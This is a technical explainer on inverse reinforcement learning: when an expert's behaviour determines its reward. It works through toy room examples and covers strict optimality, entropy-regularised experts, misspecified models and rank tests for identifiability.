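For state-only rewards in the two rooms, this determines the reward up to scaling and constant shifts. Once the worse room's reward is set to 0 and the better room's to 1, the only remaining reward is the original, 0 in A and 1 in B. This happens only because there are two states. If we add a room C and let the agent go from any room to any room, an expert who always goes to B reveals that r(B) is larger than both r(A) and r(C). With the best room's reward set to 1 and the worst room's to 0, the remaining room's reward can be any number that is at least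 0 and less than 1, and the observer doesn't know whether A or C is the worst room.

When rewards can depend on actions, a whole region of rewards remains possible even with two rooms. Because the expert's policy is strictly optimal, both penalties must be positive. This rules out the two end points of the 135° arc and the rewards that make all policies tie, but nothing inside the arc.

A strict optimum also helps when the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities, because strict inequalities can still hold despite small errors. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure this margin for error as the smallest gap in Ng and Russell's inequalities, after scaling a state-only reward so that its absolute values add up to 1. If errors in estimating the inequalities' coefficients are at most half that gap, the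 reward their method finds still makes the expert's policy optimal under the true transition probabilities. The number of samples they need grows with the square of the number of states and the inverse square of the gap. If the policy can only tie for best, the gap is 0 and no finite number of samples gives this guarantee.

A different assumption is that the expert takes each optimal action with positive probability. Skalse and colleagues call such a policy maximally supportive and prove that it determines the reward up to the changes described earlier that preserve the set of optimal policies. In each state, the actions the expert takes must therefore be equally good and all others strictly worse. A unique deterministic optimal policy is the special case in which the expert takes only one action per state.

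Ties are informative because each one gives an equation rather than an inequality. Suppose that a strictly optimal expert sometimes stays and sometimes switches in A, but always stays in B. Its penalty for staying in A must be exactly 0, and its penalty for switching out of B must be positive. So x = 0 and y is negative, which leaves a single direction and therefore a single policy ordering. This expert reveals much more than one who always switches in A, which leaves an arc of possible orderings. The exact frequencies of staying and switching in A don't matter, since a strictly optimal expert can mix equally good actions in any proportion.

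For the same reason, a randomised policy can never be the only optimal policy. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some reward if and only if it consists of all the policies that choose from a fixed list of actions in each state. For example, if playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is optimal for a reward of the kind used here, then always playing rock is optimal too.

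### Any policy is optimal under some reward

The recipe with penalties works for any policy, even one that doesn't look sensible. We can set V to 0 everywhere and give a penalty of 1 to each action the policy never takes. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) uses this construction to prove that, in every environment, every policy is optimal under some reward. If the policy is deterministic, it is the only optimal one under this reward. For example, an agent that always switches between the two rooms is optimal if staying has a penalty of 1 and switching has none.

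Finding a reward that fits is therefore no evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal. The reward in the proof is a copy of the policy written as numbers, and we could construct one for a broken thermostat as well as for a chess player. The claim that an agent maximises some reward is informative only if we limit the possible rewards in advance or use the reward to predict something beyond the behaviour we fitted.

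One such limit is to allow only state-only rewards. Always switching is then optimal from both rooms only if the rooms are equally good. So an agent that always switches is indifferent between the rooms, isn't strictly optimal, or cares about something other than which room it is in. Komanduru and Honorio sort policies by whether a state-only reward can make them strictly optimal, can only make them tie with others, or cannot make them optimal. They say that no nonzero reward works in the last case, but a nonzero constant reward makes every policy optimal, so the condition should be "no non-constant reward".

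Even these limits hold only if the observer also assumes something about the expert's competence. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves that for every policy and every reward, some way of turning rewards into behaviour produces that policy from that reward. An expert who goes to B and stays there might want to be in B and choose well, or might want to be in A and always choose the worst action. Strict optimality rules out the second explanation, but the observer has to assume it rather than infer it from the data.

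### Choosing one reward from the cone

Ng and Russell's heuristic for separating the expert from the alternatives is a maximum-margin rule. In the form that Komanduru and Honorio give, it is a linear programme that maximises

Σ over states of (the smallest gap between the expert's action and another action) − w Σ |R(s)|.

The gaps are the entries on the left-hand side of Ng and Russell's inequalities. The reward must satisfy those inequalities. In addition, no |R(s)| may exceed a fixed maximum, because otherwise we could increase the gaps without limit by scaling up the reward. The weight w controls how strongly the rule favours small rewards with many zeros.

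For the two rooms, with a maximum of 1, the rule maximises

2[r(B) − r(A)] − w(|r(A)| + |r(B)|).

If w is below 2, the rule returns a reward of −1 in A and 1 in B, which ranks policies the same way as the true reward. If w is above 2, the preference for small numbers is too strong, and the rule returns 0 in both rooms, which is the reward it was meant to avoid.

In the three-room version, the rule makes A and C equally good, which the data alone do not imply. The smallest gap in every room is r(B) minus the larger of r(A) and r(C). Lowering only one of r(A) and r(C) below the other never increases this gap, so separating them has no benefit under the rule. With w below 1.5, the rule assigns −1 to A and C and 1 to B. With w between 1.5 and 3, it assigns 0 to A and C and 1 to B.

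Suppose the expert's true reward is 0 in A, 1 in B and 0.9 in C. The expert still always goes to B, so the rule gives the same answer. If B then closes, the expert will go to C, but the learned reward gives no reason to prefer C to A. More observations of the expert going to B cannot correct this, because the rule introduced the tie.

Komanduru and Honorio explain that Ng and Russell chose their criteria so that the linear programme would have a unique solution. This uniqueness is a property of the programme, not evidence about the expert. Their own method finds the reward with the smallest sum of absolute values for which every gap is at least 1. In their experiments with estimated transition probabilities, it was better than Ng and Russell's method at producing rewards that make the expert's policy optimal under the true probabilities. But that test only checks whether a reward lies in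 the cone. In the three rooms, their method assigns 0 to A, 1 to B and 0 to C, which passes the test but doesn't reflect the expert's preference for C over A.

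## Reading a reward from the expert's action probabilities

An entropy-regularised expert is less likely to make mistakes that lose more reward, so its action probabilities carry information about the size of the rewards. Suppose our expert switches from A to B with probability 0.75 and stays in B with probability 0.75. An observer who knows λ, γ and the transition probabilities can turn these action probabilities into equations for the reward, whereas a strictly optimal expert gave only inequalities.

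### Deriving the formula

Let V(s) be the most that the expert can expect from state s onwards, counting both the reward and λ times the entropy of its choices. Taking action a first is worth

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(next state)].

In each state, the expert chooses the probabilities π(a|s) that maximise

Σ over actions of π(a|s) [Q(s, a) − λ log π(a|s)],

where log is the natural logarithm. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot help, so the expression in square brackets must be the same for every action. The sum is then equal to that common value, which is therefore V(s). This gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and substituting for Q gives

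r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(next state)].

The observer knows the expert's policy π but not V, and Cao and colleagues prove that π does not constrain V. For any function v of the state, replacing V with v in the formula gives exactly one reward for which π is optimal and v is the value function.

The proof starts from the fact that the probabilities in each state add up to 1, which means that the true value function must satisfy

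V(s) = λ log Σ exp([r(s, a) + γ E[V(next state)]]/λ).

If we define r by the formula with v in place of V, then v satisfies this equation, because the right-hand side becomes v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s), whose last term is 0. No other function satisfies it. If V were another solution, the largest value of V − v over all states would be at most γ times itself, so it could not be positive. Similarly, the smallest value could not be negative.

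The formula resembles the one for a strictly optimal expert, V(s) − γ E[V(next state)] − p(s, a), in which the penalty p for an unused action could be any non-negative number. Here the penalty is −λ log π(a|s), which the observer can measure. With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.29 for an action the expert takes 75% of the time and 1.39 for one it takes 25% of the time.

Counting the unknowns gives the same result. A reward has |S||A| unknown numbers, but the policy supplies only |S|(|A| − 1) independent ones, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves |S| free numbers, which are the values of v. In the two rooms, these are v(A) and v(B).

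Two rewards that fit the same policy differ only in the choice of v, and changing v is potential shaping, so the reward is identifiable up to potential shaping. Since shaping never changes the policy ordering, the expert's action probabilities determine the whole ordering. In the two rooms, they leave a single possible direction, whereas a strictly optimal expert left a 135° arc of possible orderings. They also fix the scale of the reward if the observer knows λ.

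### The two rooms, backwards and forwards

Here are three of the rewards that fit our expert when λ = 1 and γ = 0.5:

| v(A) | v(B) | A, stay | A, switch | B, stay | B, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.39 | −0.29 | −0.29 | −1.39 |
| 0 | 10 | −1.39 | −5.29 | 4.71 | 8.61 |
| 2.77 | 4.97 | 0 | 0 | 2.20 | 2.20 |

Under the second reward, an agent in A still does better by switching to B, even though the reward penalises moving to B and favours leaving it. Switching gives a reward of −5.29, but the discounted value of being in B is 5, so the total is −0.29. The total for staying in A is −1.39, so switching is better by log 3, as it is under the other two rewards. All three rewards rank every policy in the same order as the original reward of 0 in A and 1 in B.

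The first reward, the logarithm of the policy, explains the behaviour of a myopic expert, who considers only the immediate reward of each action. Cao and colleagues argue that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume such an expert, because they treat an action's probability as proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. The log-policy reward always reproduces the policy, but only because it stores the policy itself. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that searching among rewards of the form λ log π is equivalent to fitting a policy to the expert's record by maximum likelihood, without using a reward. It also extends the identifiability results to continuous states and actions, such as positions and steering angles.

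Only the third reward depends on the room alone. To find it, we require both actions in A to earn the same:

log 0.25 + v(A) − 0.5 v(A) = log 0.75 + v(A) − 0.5 v(B).

This gives v(B) − v(A) = 2 log 3. The corresponding condition in B is the same equation, because the expert favours B equally strongly in both rooms; otherwise no state-only reward would fit. Comparing the rewards for staying in each room then gives

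r(B) − r(A) = λ log 3/γ = 2.20.

We divide by γ because an action affects only the next room, whose reward the expert discounts by one step. A less patient expert needs a larger reward to show the same preference.

We can check the answer by solving the problem forwards, with a reward of 0 in A and 2.20 in B. The expert's values are V(A) = 2.77 and V(B) = 4.97. In either room, an action that leads to A is worth 0.5 × 2.77 = 1.39 from the next step on, and one that leads to B is worth 0.5 × 4.97 = 2.48. The difference is log 3, so the expert favours B by 3 to 1, as observed. If the reward in B were 1, the expert would choose B only 62% of the time.

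Action probabilities also show how the expert ranks options that a strictly optimal expert would never choose. In the earlier example with three rooms, the true rewards were 0 in A, 1 in B and 0.9 in C, but an expert who always went to B gave the observer no evidence that C was better than A. An entropy-regularised expert with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5 goes to A, B and C with probabilities of about 24%, 39% and 37%. Taking the logarithms of the ratios of B's and C's probabilities to A's, and dividing by γ, recovers the differences in reward from A, which are 1 and 0.9. The observer therefore has a reason to predict that the expert will favour C if B closes.

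Without a restriction such as state-only rewards, the free values of v can lead to wrong rewards in practice. Cao and colleagues generated a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions, which has 50 unknown rewards but only 40 independent action probabilities, leaving 10 values free. They ran a numerical search from six random starting points, using the exact policy and transition probabilities. The search found rewards whose optimal policies matched the expert's with errors on the order of 0.0001, but the rewards were clearly wrong.

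### The randomness has to be of the right kind

The formula uses the logarithm of every action probability, so it fails if any of them is 0. The entropy term prevents this when rewards are finite. As an action's probability approaches 0, the entropy gained per unit of added probability grows without limit, so the expert always gives the action some probability. Other terms that encourage randomness may not rule out zero probabilities.

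Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with one state and two actions, which earn rewards of 0 and 2. With entropy regularisation and λ = 1, the expert takes the actions with probabilities 0.12 and 0.88, and the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities recovers the reward gap of 2. They then replace the entropy term with a penalty of half the sum of the squared probabilities. This also discourages certainty, since the penalty is 1/2 when the expert always takes one action and 1/4 when it chooses both with equal probability. For a gap g between 0 and 1, the better action has probability (1 + g)/2. This probability reaches 1 at g = 1 and stays there for larger gaps. The expert in the example therefore always takes the better action, and the observer learns only that the gap is at least 1.

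Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this happens more generally. When the expert never uses an action, we can lower that action's reward as far as we like without changing the optimal policy. If the expert uses every action, the reward is identifiable up to potential shaping. They show that a regulariser guarantees that the expert uses every action if its slope becomes infinite as any probability approaches 0. Entropy meets this condition, but the squared penalty and sparse Tsallis entropy do not. Some researchers use sparse Tsallis entropy because it lets the agent ignore bad actions.

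In the same example, the size of the inferred gap depends on the assumed kind of randomness even when the expert uses both actions. If the expert chooses the better action with probability 0.75, the observer infers a gap of 1.10 under entropy regularisation and 0.5 under the squared penalty, and both models fit the behaviour exactly.

### What survives if the model is wrong

The main objection to the formula is that its result depends on the observer's model, which turns the expert's odds of 3 to 1 into a reward difference of 2.20. If the model is wrong, that difference may reflect the model's assumptions more than the expert's preferences.

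The table shows how three errors change the state-only answer in the two rooms. The last column gives the guarantee when the reward can be any function of the state and action.

| Observer's error | r(B) − r(A) | Guarantee for unrestricted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.20 | Correct up to potential shaping |
| Assumes λ = 2 instead of 1 | 4.39 | Correct policy ordering |
| Assumes γ = 0.9 instead of 0.5 | 1.22 | None, even for the optimal policies |
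| Assumes each action leads to the wrong room 10% of the time | 2.75 | None, even for the optimal policies |

Assuming the wrong λ doesn't change how the learned reward orders policies. The formula multiplies the logarithms by λ, so a wrong positive value gives a scaled version of the true reward, apart from shaping. Skalse and Abate prove that the ordering stays correct even if the true λ varies with the reward, and that the entropy model doesn't guarantee the correct ordering under any other departure from its assumptions. The scale still matters if the observer wants to compare the learned reward with something in other units, such as the price of a toll or another expert's reward.

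Errors in γ are much more dangerous, because shaping that is harmless under one discount factor changes the policy ordering under another. Suppose the true γ is 0.5 and the observer assumes 0.51. Every choice of v still fits the expert's action probabilities, including v(A) = 0 and v(B) = 1,000. The resulting reward contains the term −0.51 v(next state). With the true γ, −0.5 v(next state) of this would be harmless shaping, but the remaining −0.01 v(next state) subtracts 10 from the reward for every arrival in B. An agent that maximises this reward with γ = 0.5 never leaves A, although the reward was inferred from an expert who prefers B.

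Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen however small the error is. They measure how far the learned reward is from the true one with the STARC distance, which runs from 0 to 1. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the expert's, and actions make some difference in the environment, the distance cannot be guaranteed to stay below any limit smaller than 0.5. The same holds for any error in the transition probabilities. They describe rewards at a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal. Their proofs cover both strictly optimal and entropy-regularised experts, and they expect the result for the discount factor to apply to almost any model with ordinary exponential discounting. That result matters particularly when the expert is a person, because published estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely.

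These are worst-case results, and explaining a mild preference in the example required a value of 1,000 in B. If the observer rules out values above 10 in magnitude, the fine or bonus for arriving in a room can be at most 0.1, which is too small to reverse the preference for B. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may remove the bad cases, but the true reward must then be among those that remain.

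In the two rooms, the state-only restriction is enough to get the policy ordering right, because every assumed γ between 0 and 1 gives a positive difference and keeps B ahead of A. When rewards arrive at different times, though, a wrong γ can still produce the wrong ordering. Suppose that an expert chooses equally often between a prize at the next step and another prize one step later. If γ is 0.5, the later prize must be worth twice as much as the earlier one. An observer who assumes that γ is 0.9 infers that it is worth only 1.11 times as much. Under the true γ, this learned reward makes the earlier prize clearly better, even though the expert is indifferent.

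Small errors in the observed policy can also cause large errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any continuous model of the expert, two policies can be as close as we like while their rewards are almost as far apart as the STARC distance allows. This can happen when the expert is nearly indifferent. If r(B) − r(A) is 0.01, the expert chooses B with probability 0.501, and if it is −0.01, with probability 0.499. The two rewards order the policies in opposite ways, but the expert's behaviour is almost the same. Small errors matter less when the expert has a clear preference. If our observer records 74% or 76% instead of 75%, the inferred difference changes only to 2.09 or 2.31.

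One can also be mistaken about how the expert looks ahead. A common alternative to the entropy model is the Boltzmann-rational expert, which Skalse and colleagues define as choosing actions with probabilities proportional to exp(β × the action's value). Here β plays the role of 1/λ, and the value is calculated as if the expert will choose perfectly afterwards. An entropy-regularised expert instead plans to keep choosing randomly and values future opportunities to do so. Both models give 2.20 in the two rooms with state-only rewards, but elsewhere the best action can differ between them.

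An expert chooses between two doors, each with eight actions behind it. Behind the left door only one action is safe and the rest are ruinous, while behind the right door all eight are equally good. Both routes then lead to the same state. Choosing the left door earns 0.5 more, so it is better if only rewards count. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, an entropy-regularised expert expects an entropy bonus of 0.5 × log 8 = 1.04 behind the right door and almost none behind the left, so it goes right 63% of the time. An observer who mistakes this expert for a Boltzmann-rational one concludes that the right door is better.

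The Boltzmann model is more robust to other errors. Skalse and Abate prove that the model recovers the correct optimal policies whenever the expert takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, even if the probabilities don't follow the Boltzmann rule. For recovering the full policy ordering, it is robust only to a wrong β. By contrast, they find that assuming strict optimality is not robust to any misspecification.

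The expert may also fail to consider some of its options. If it doesn't know that a door exists, it uses the door with probability 0. The formula then assigns the door a reward of minus infinity, so an observer would mistake the expert's ignorance for dislike. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who show that mistakes about which options an expert considered can sometimes be catastrophic for reward inference.

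Imitation is easier to protect from these errors. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that, with enough demonstrations, the policy they learn comes close to the best imitation that the chosen class of rewards allows, even if the expert doesn't fit the model. But they measure errors in the reward against the best-fitting reward in the class, and they do not assume in general that the expert is optimal for any reward in it. Their guarantee therefore supports copying the expert in the same environment, but does not show that the learned reward is what the expert wants.

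### If the expert's rationality is unknown too

Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to infer both the reward and a model of the expert. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, a rule that turns any reward into a policy and so contains all of the person's skill and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, which is compatible with every reward.

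An assistant acting on the person's behalf could do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show that, whatever policy the assistant follows, under some possible reward it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Any such pair produces the policy when we apply the planner to the reward, so it can be hardly any simpler than the policy itself. But three degenerate pairs come close to that limit, because a short program can build them from the policy. For an expert who always switches in A and stays in B, they are:

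- a planner that produces this policy whatever the reward is, with a reward of 0 everywhere;
- a greedy planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for switching in A and staying in B and 0 for the other actions;
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of the previous reward.

They argue that a realistic account of a person's goals and biases is more complex than these degenerate pairs. Even if we exclude the degenerate pairs, every reasonable pair has an opposite of similar complexity, because a short program can reverse the reward and make the planner pursue the reverse of whatever reward it receives. Under the reversed explanation, our noisy expert values B 2.20 less than A and chooses the worse action 75% of the time. Observing the expert in more environments would not help, because both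 explanations predict the same behaviour in all of them.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the two explanations to two theories of gravity that make identical predictions. Evidence can never change the theories' relative probability, and a physicist can use either. With preferences, the choice matters once somebody acts on it, because a helper who believes the original explanation takes the expert to B, while one who believes the reversed explanation takes the expert to A.

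One reply is that the same argument would make a preference for simple theories useless in physics, a conclusion few people accept. A record of the physical world can also be split into laws and initial conditions in degenerate ways, for example by putting every event into the initial conditions and leaving the laws empty. But the parallel holds only if a person's mind really contains a separate reward, as the world seems to have separate laws. If behaviour comes from a mixture of habits and drives, there may be no true division to find. The result also depends on the programming language used to define simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the realistic pair would be the shortest in a suitably chosen language, and that what counts as a reasonable language is an open problem.

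Another reply is to use evidence from outside the record of behaviour. Skalse and Abate review models that include findings from psychology, such as sensitivity to risk and hyperbolic discounting, in which people are especially impatient about short delays. They report that Chan and colleagues confirmed in experiments that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that improving the model reduces them. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data in a separate step before inferring the reward, but had significant practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate doubt that any realistic model of human behaviour will be entirely free of error.

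Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation cannot supply. They point out that people often agree when they judge one another to be irrational, which suggests that people already share such assumptions. A modest assumption can be enough for some purposes. If we assume that an expert who takes every action some of the time takes the best ones most often, we can rule out the reversed explanation of our noisy expert. By Skalse and Abate's result for the Boltzmann model, an observer who also knows γ and the transition probabilities can then recover the optimal policies, but not how much better B is than A.

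## Testing whether restrictions on the reward leave one answer

The action probabilities of an entropy-regularised expert leave one free number per state, because the reward

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(next state)]

fits for any function v. An observer can try to remove this freedom by assuming something about the form of the reward. It is then worth asking whether any reward of that form fits the expert, and whether more than one does. The expert's behaviour decides whether a fit exists, and can refute the assumption. Whether the fit is unique usually depends only on the environment, so an observer can often check this before collecting any data.

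The aim is to know the reward up to a constant shift. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that reliable forecasts require this. If two rewards fit the expert's behaviour but differ by more than a constant, an arbitrarily small change to the transition probabilities, perhaps combined with a different constraint threshold, can make their best policies differ.

The examples below again use λ = 1, γ = 0.5 and, unless stated otherwise, the expert who chooses B over A by 3 to 1 in both rooms.

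### Rewards that depend only on the state

If the reward doesn't depend on the action, the formula must give the same number for every action in a state. Comparing an action a with a reference action a₀ gives

λ [log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s)] = γ {E[v(next state) | a] − E[v(next state) | a₀]}.

Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward fits if and only if a single v solves these equations for all states and actions. One fits our expert, because the equations for both rooms give 0.5[v(B) − v(A)] = log 3. If the expert stayed in B 90% of the time instead of 75%, the equations for B would give log 9 while those for A still gave log 3, so no state-only reward would fit.

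Passing this check doesn't prove that the reward depends only on the state. An expert who receives a reward of 1.10 for each choice that leads to B, and none for being in B, also chooses B with odds of 3 to 1.

If v is a solution, then v + u is another solution exactly when, in every state, the expected value of u at the next step is the same for all actions. Constant functions always have this property, and they only shift the reward by a constant. The reward is therefore unique up to a constant exactly when no other function has this property. Cao and colleagues subtract the transition matrix of a₀ from that of each other action, and require that only constant vectors lie in the kernel of every difference matrix, meaning that every difference matrix maps them to zero. We can test this by stacking the difference matrices and checking that the result has rank |S| − 1. For the two rooms, the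 stack has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so its rank is 1, as required.

A simpler test works when transitions are deterministic. Two states are linked if both can follow the same state, and the environment passes if the links connect all the states. Cao and colleagues call such an environment reward-decomposable, and prove that, with deterministic transitions, state-only rewards are identifiable up to a constant if and only if the environment passes. The two rooms pass because both A and B can follow A.

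For an environment that fails, suppose an agent in A must go to B or C, and an agent in B or C must return to A. B and C are linked, but nothing links them to A. These two rewards give every policy that starts in A the same return:

| Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | −1 | −2 |

The second reward gives 1 more for each visit to A and 2 less at the next step. Discounting halves the later change, so the two cancel. They no longer cancel if the agent can also stay in A. A strictly optimal agent would then alternate between A and B under the first reward, but never leave A under the second.

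When transitions are random, linked states do not guarantee a single answer. Suppose there are three rooms, A, B and C, and two actions. From every room, one action leads to A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the other with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. All the rooms are linked, but both actions lead to C with the same probability, so the reward in C could be anything without affecting behaviour. Cao and colleagues prove that the link test works again if each state has as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states. The example fails this condition because each room has three possible next rooms but only two actions.

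This corrects an earlier result by Fu and colleagues (2018), who introduced the link condition under the name "decomposable". Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's transitions from a learner's, and splits the classifier's score into a state-only reward and a shaping term. According to Cao and colleagues, the 2018 theorem is imprecise about the role of the choice of actions, and false on some readings. Kang shows that the theorem holds for deterministic transitions if every state can be reached in one step from some state, the links connect all the states, and training reaches its exact optimum. With random transitions, the classifier's score depends on the next state that actually occurred, but the expert's choice depends on an average over possible next states. Using the average in place of the observed state removes this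 mismatch, but the reward is still ambiguous if some non-constant function of the state has the same expected value at the next step under every action.

Rawat and Rust illustrate the value of a transferable reward with an experiment by Fu and colleagues, who disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A policy trained by imitation failed completely, but the robot developed a new crawling gait using the learned reward. However, Rawat and Rust add that state-only rewards are rarely realistic in economics, where the benefit or cost often comes from the action itself.

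### Rewards built from known features

A less restrictive assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as being in a certain room or switching rooms, with only the weights unknown. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a rank test for this case. When there are no constraints, the test checks whether any combination of the features amounts to potential shaping.

To run the test, write each feature as a list with one entry per state-action pair. Then add one shaping list for each state x, whose entry for (s, a) is 1 if s = x and 0 otherwise, minus γ times the probability that a leads from s to x. For the two rooms, this gives:

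| List | A, stay | A, switch | B, stay | B, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping for A | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Shaping for B | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Being in B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Switching | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Choosing B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The test compares the rank of all the lists combined to the sum of two ranks, that of the features and that of the shaping lists. If the two are equal and the true reward is a combination of the features, no other reward fits, not even the true reward plus a constant.

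The features "being in B" and "switching" pass the test because the combined rank is 4. A reward built from them fits the expert who switches to B 75% of the time and stays there 90% of the time, whom no state-only reward fits. The only solution is a reward of 2.93 for being in B and a penalty of 0.55 for switching. Moving to B is less attractive than staying there because moving incurs the switching penalty.

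"Being in B" and "choosing B" fail the test because the combined rank is only 3. Subtracting half of "choosing B" from "being in B" gives the shaping list for B. A reward of 1 for being in B is worth 0.5 one step earlier, when the agent chooses B. Our original expert's reward may therefore be 2.20 for being in B, 1.10 for choosing it, or a mixture of the two.

The shortfall in rank is the number of independent directions in which the reward remains ambiguous. One of these may be harmless because it only adds a constant to the reward. With a feature for each room, the reward can be any function of the state, including a constant, which is a form of shaping. The test therefore has a shortfall of 1 even though the reward is unique up to a constant. Dropping the feature for room A sets that room's reward to 0 and removes the shortfall.

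The test also limits the number of independent features to |S|(|A| − 1), because the shaping lists take up |S| of the |S||A| dimensions. At this limit, passing the test means that every policy with positive probabilities has a reward that fits it, so behaviour can no longer refute the choice of features. (When the expert also faces active constraints, their cost functions join the shaping lists, which makes the test harder to pass.)

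A rank test shows only whether the answer is unique, but an observer with limited data also needs to know how much errors in the data grow in the recovered reward. Cao and colleagues recommend checking how close the system of equations is to losing rank. In the two rooms, the state-only reward difference is the log-odds divided by γ. This answer is unique for every γ above 0, but with γ = 0.01 an error of 0.05 in the log-odds becomes an error of 5 in the reward difference.

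### Fixing the reward of one action in every state

Econometric models of dynamic choice often assume that the reward of one action, called the reference action or anchor, is known in each state. Kang gives the example of economist John Rust's model of when to replace bus engines. The anchor is replacing the engine, and the modeller specifies its payoff in advance.

One known reward per state is exactly enough to determine v. If aₛ is the anchor in state s, rearranging the formula gives

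v(s) = r(s, aₛ) − λ log π(aₛ|s) + γ E[v(next state) | aₛ].

Everything on the right is known except v. The equation has the same form as the one for the return of a policy that always takes the anchor action, so it has a unique solution when γ is below 1. Putting v back into the formula gives the rewards of all other actions. Kang credits this result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002).

This method gives an answer for every environment and every policy with positive probabilities, so one expert's behaviour can never show that the assumed rewards are wrong. Suppose our expert's true reward is 0 in A and 2.20 in B. An observer who assumes that staying earns 0 in both rooms finds v(A) = 2.77 and v(B) = 0.58, and concludes that the expert gains 2.20 by entering B and loses 2.20 by leaving it. This reward reproduces the behaviour perfectly. Another observer, who assumes that switching earns 0 in both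 rooms, finds a third reward that also fits.

The last two columns of the table give the forecast probability that the expert chooses "switch" in A after a change to the environment:

| Reward | A, stay | A, switch | B, stay | B, switch | After a fee of 1 per step in B | After the door out of A jams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 65% | 50% |
| Staying assumed to earn 0 | 0 | 2.20 | 0 | −2.20 | 65% | 90% |
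| Switching assumed to earn 0 | −0.73 | 0 | 0.73 | 0 | 65% | 68% |

All three rewards give the same forecast when the fee is added, because they differ only by potential shaping and adding the same fee to each doesn't change that. When the door jams, "switch" leaves the expert in A, and the forecasts differ. The expert now has no reason to prefer either action, but the first observer expects it to choose "switch" 90% of the time, more often than when the door worked.

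Kang calls the anchor assumption "a normalization, not a restriction", while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang is right that it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can explain. But setting a zero point for the whole reward takes only one number, and this assumption supplies one for every state. The remaining numbers are claims about how much the expert values one state compared with another. By assuming that staying earns 0 in both rooms, the first observer ruled out the possibility that the expert simply likes being in B.

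The assumption is more convincing when the anchor has a real, known payoff. Rawat and Rust discuss a 2026 study of serialised-fiction readers by Lee and colleagues. Readers can always quit, and Lee and colleagues assume that quitting earns 0 and ends the process. Without such an option, an observer can repeat the forecast with different anchor rewards. If the forecasts differ, as in the last column, they depend on the assumption. Rawat and Rust also cite Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021), who show that important classes of forecasts do not depend on this assumption.

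### A deadline and a reward that stays the same

An expert who faces a known deadline behaves differently as it approaches, and these changes can reveal the reward. Suppose the task ends after T steps, nothing afterwards matters, and the reward for each state-action pair is the same at every step.

At the last step, the expert's action probabilities depend only on immediate rewards. Our expert, which earns 0 in A and 2.20 in B, chooses each action half the time at that step because its choice no longer affects what it earns. At every earlier step it chooses B 75% of the time. An expert that earns 1.10 for choosing B would choose it 75% of the time at every step, including the last. Without a deadline, no record of their behaviour could distinguish the two experts.

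In the two rooms, two steps of the expert's behaviour are enough to determine all four rewards up to a constant, without assuming that the reward is state-only. The expert's choices at the last step show how the actions in each room compare, and its choices at the step before show how much more it values being in B than in A at the last step.

Cao and colleagues extend this argument to longer tasks. Let v(s) now be the expert's value in state s at the last step. The last step's probabilities give r(s, a) = v(s) + λ log π(a|s), so v is all that remains unknown. Now take any sequence of T actions. Applying the value equation to each action in turn gives

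value at the start = known terms + Σ over states of (discounted visits to s) × v(s).

The equation holds even for actions the expert rarely takes, because the expert's action probabilities reflect the value of every action. Each sequence of actions therefore supplies one equation. When every state is possible at the last step, the reward is unique up to a constant if the lists of visits have rank |S|, and remains ambiguous if the rank is lower.

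Cao and colleagues illustrate this with three states. From A the agent can go to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. There is a cycle of length 2 (A, B, A) and one of length 3 (A, C, B, A). Without discounting, three paths that cover seven steps have these visits:

| Path | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B, A, C, B, A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A, B, A, C, B, A, B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A, B, A, B, A, B, A | 4 | 3 | 0 |

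All three paths start in A, so their equations have the same value at the start. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives v(C) − v(B), and subtracting the third from the second gives v(C) − v(A). The observer then knows v up to a constant.

The cycle lengths must have no common factor above 1. If C led back to A instead of to B, both cycles would have length 2, and every seven-step path would visit A exactly four times. Every equation would then include the same number of visits to A, so the equations could not be used to determine how A compares with the other states. This environment failed the link test above, and the same two rewards remain indistinguishable.

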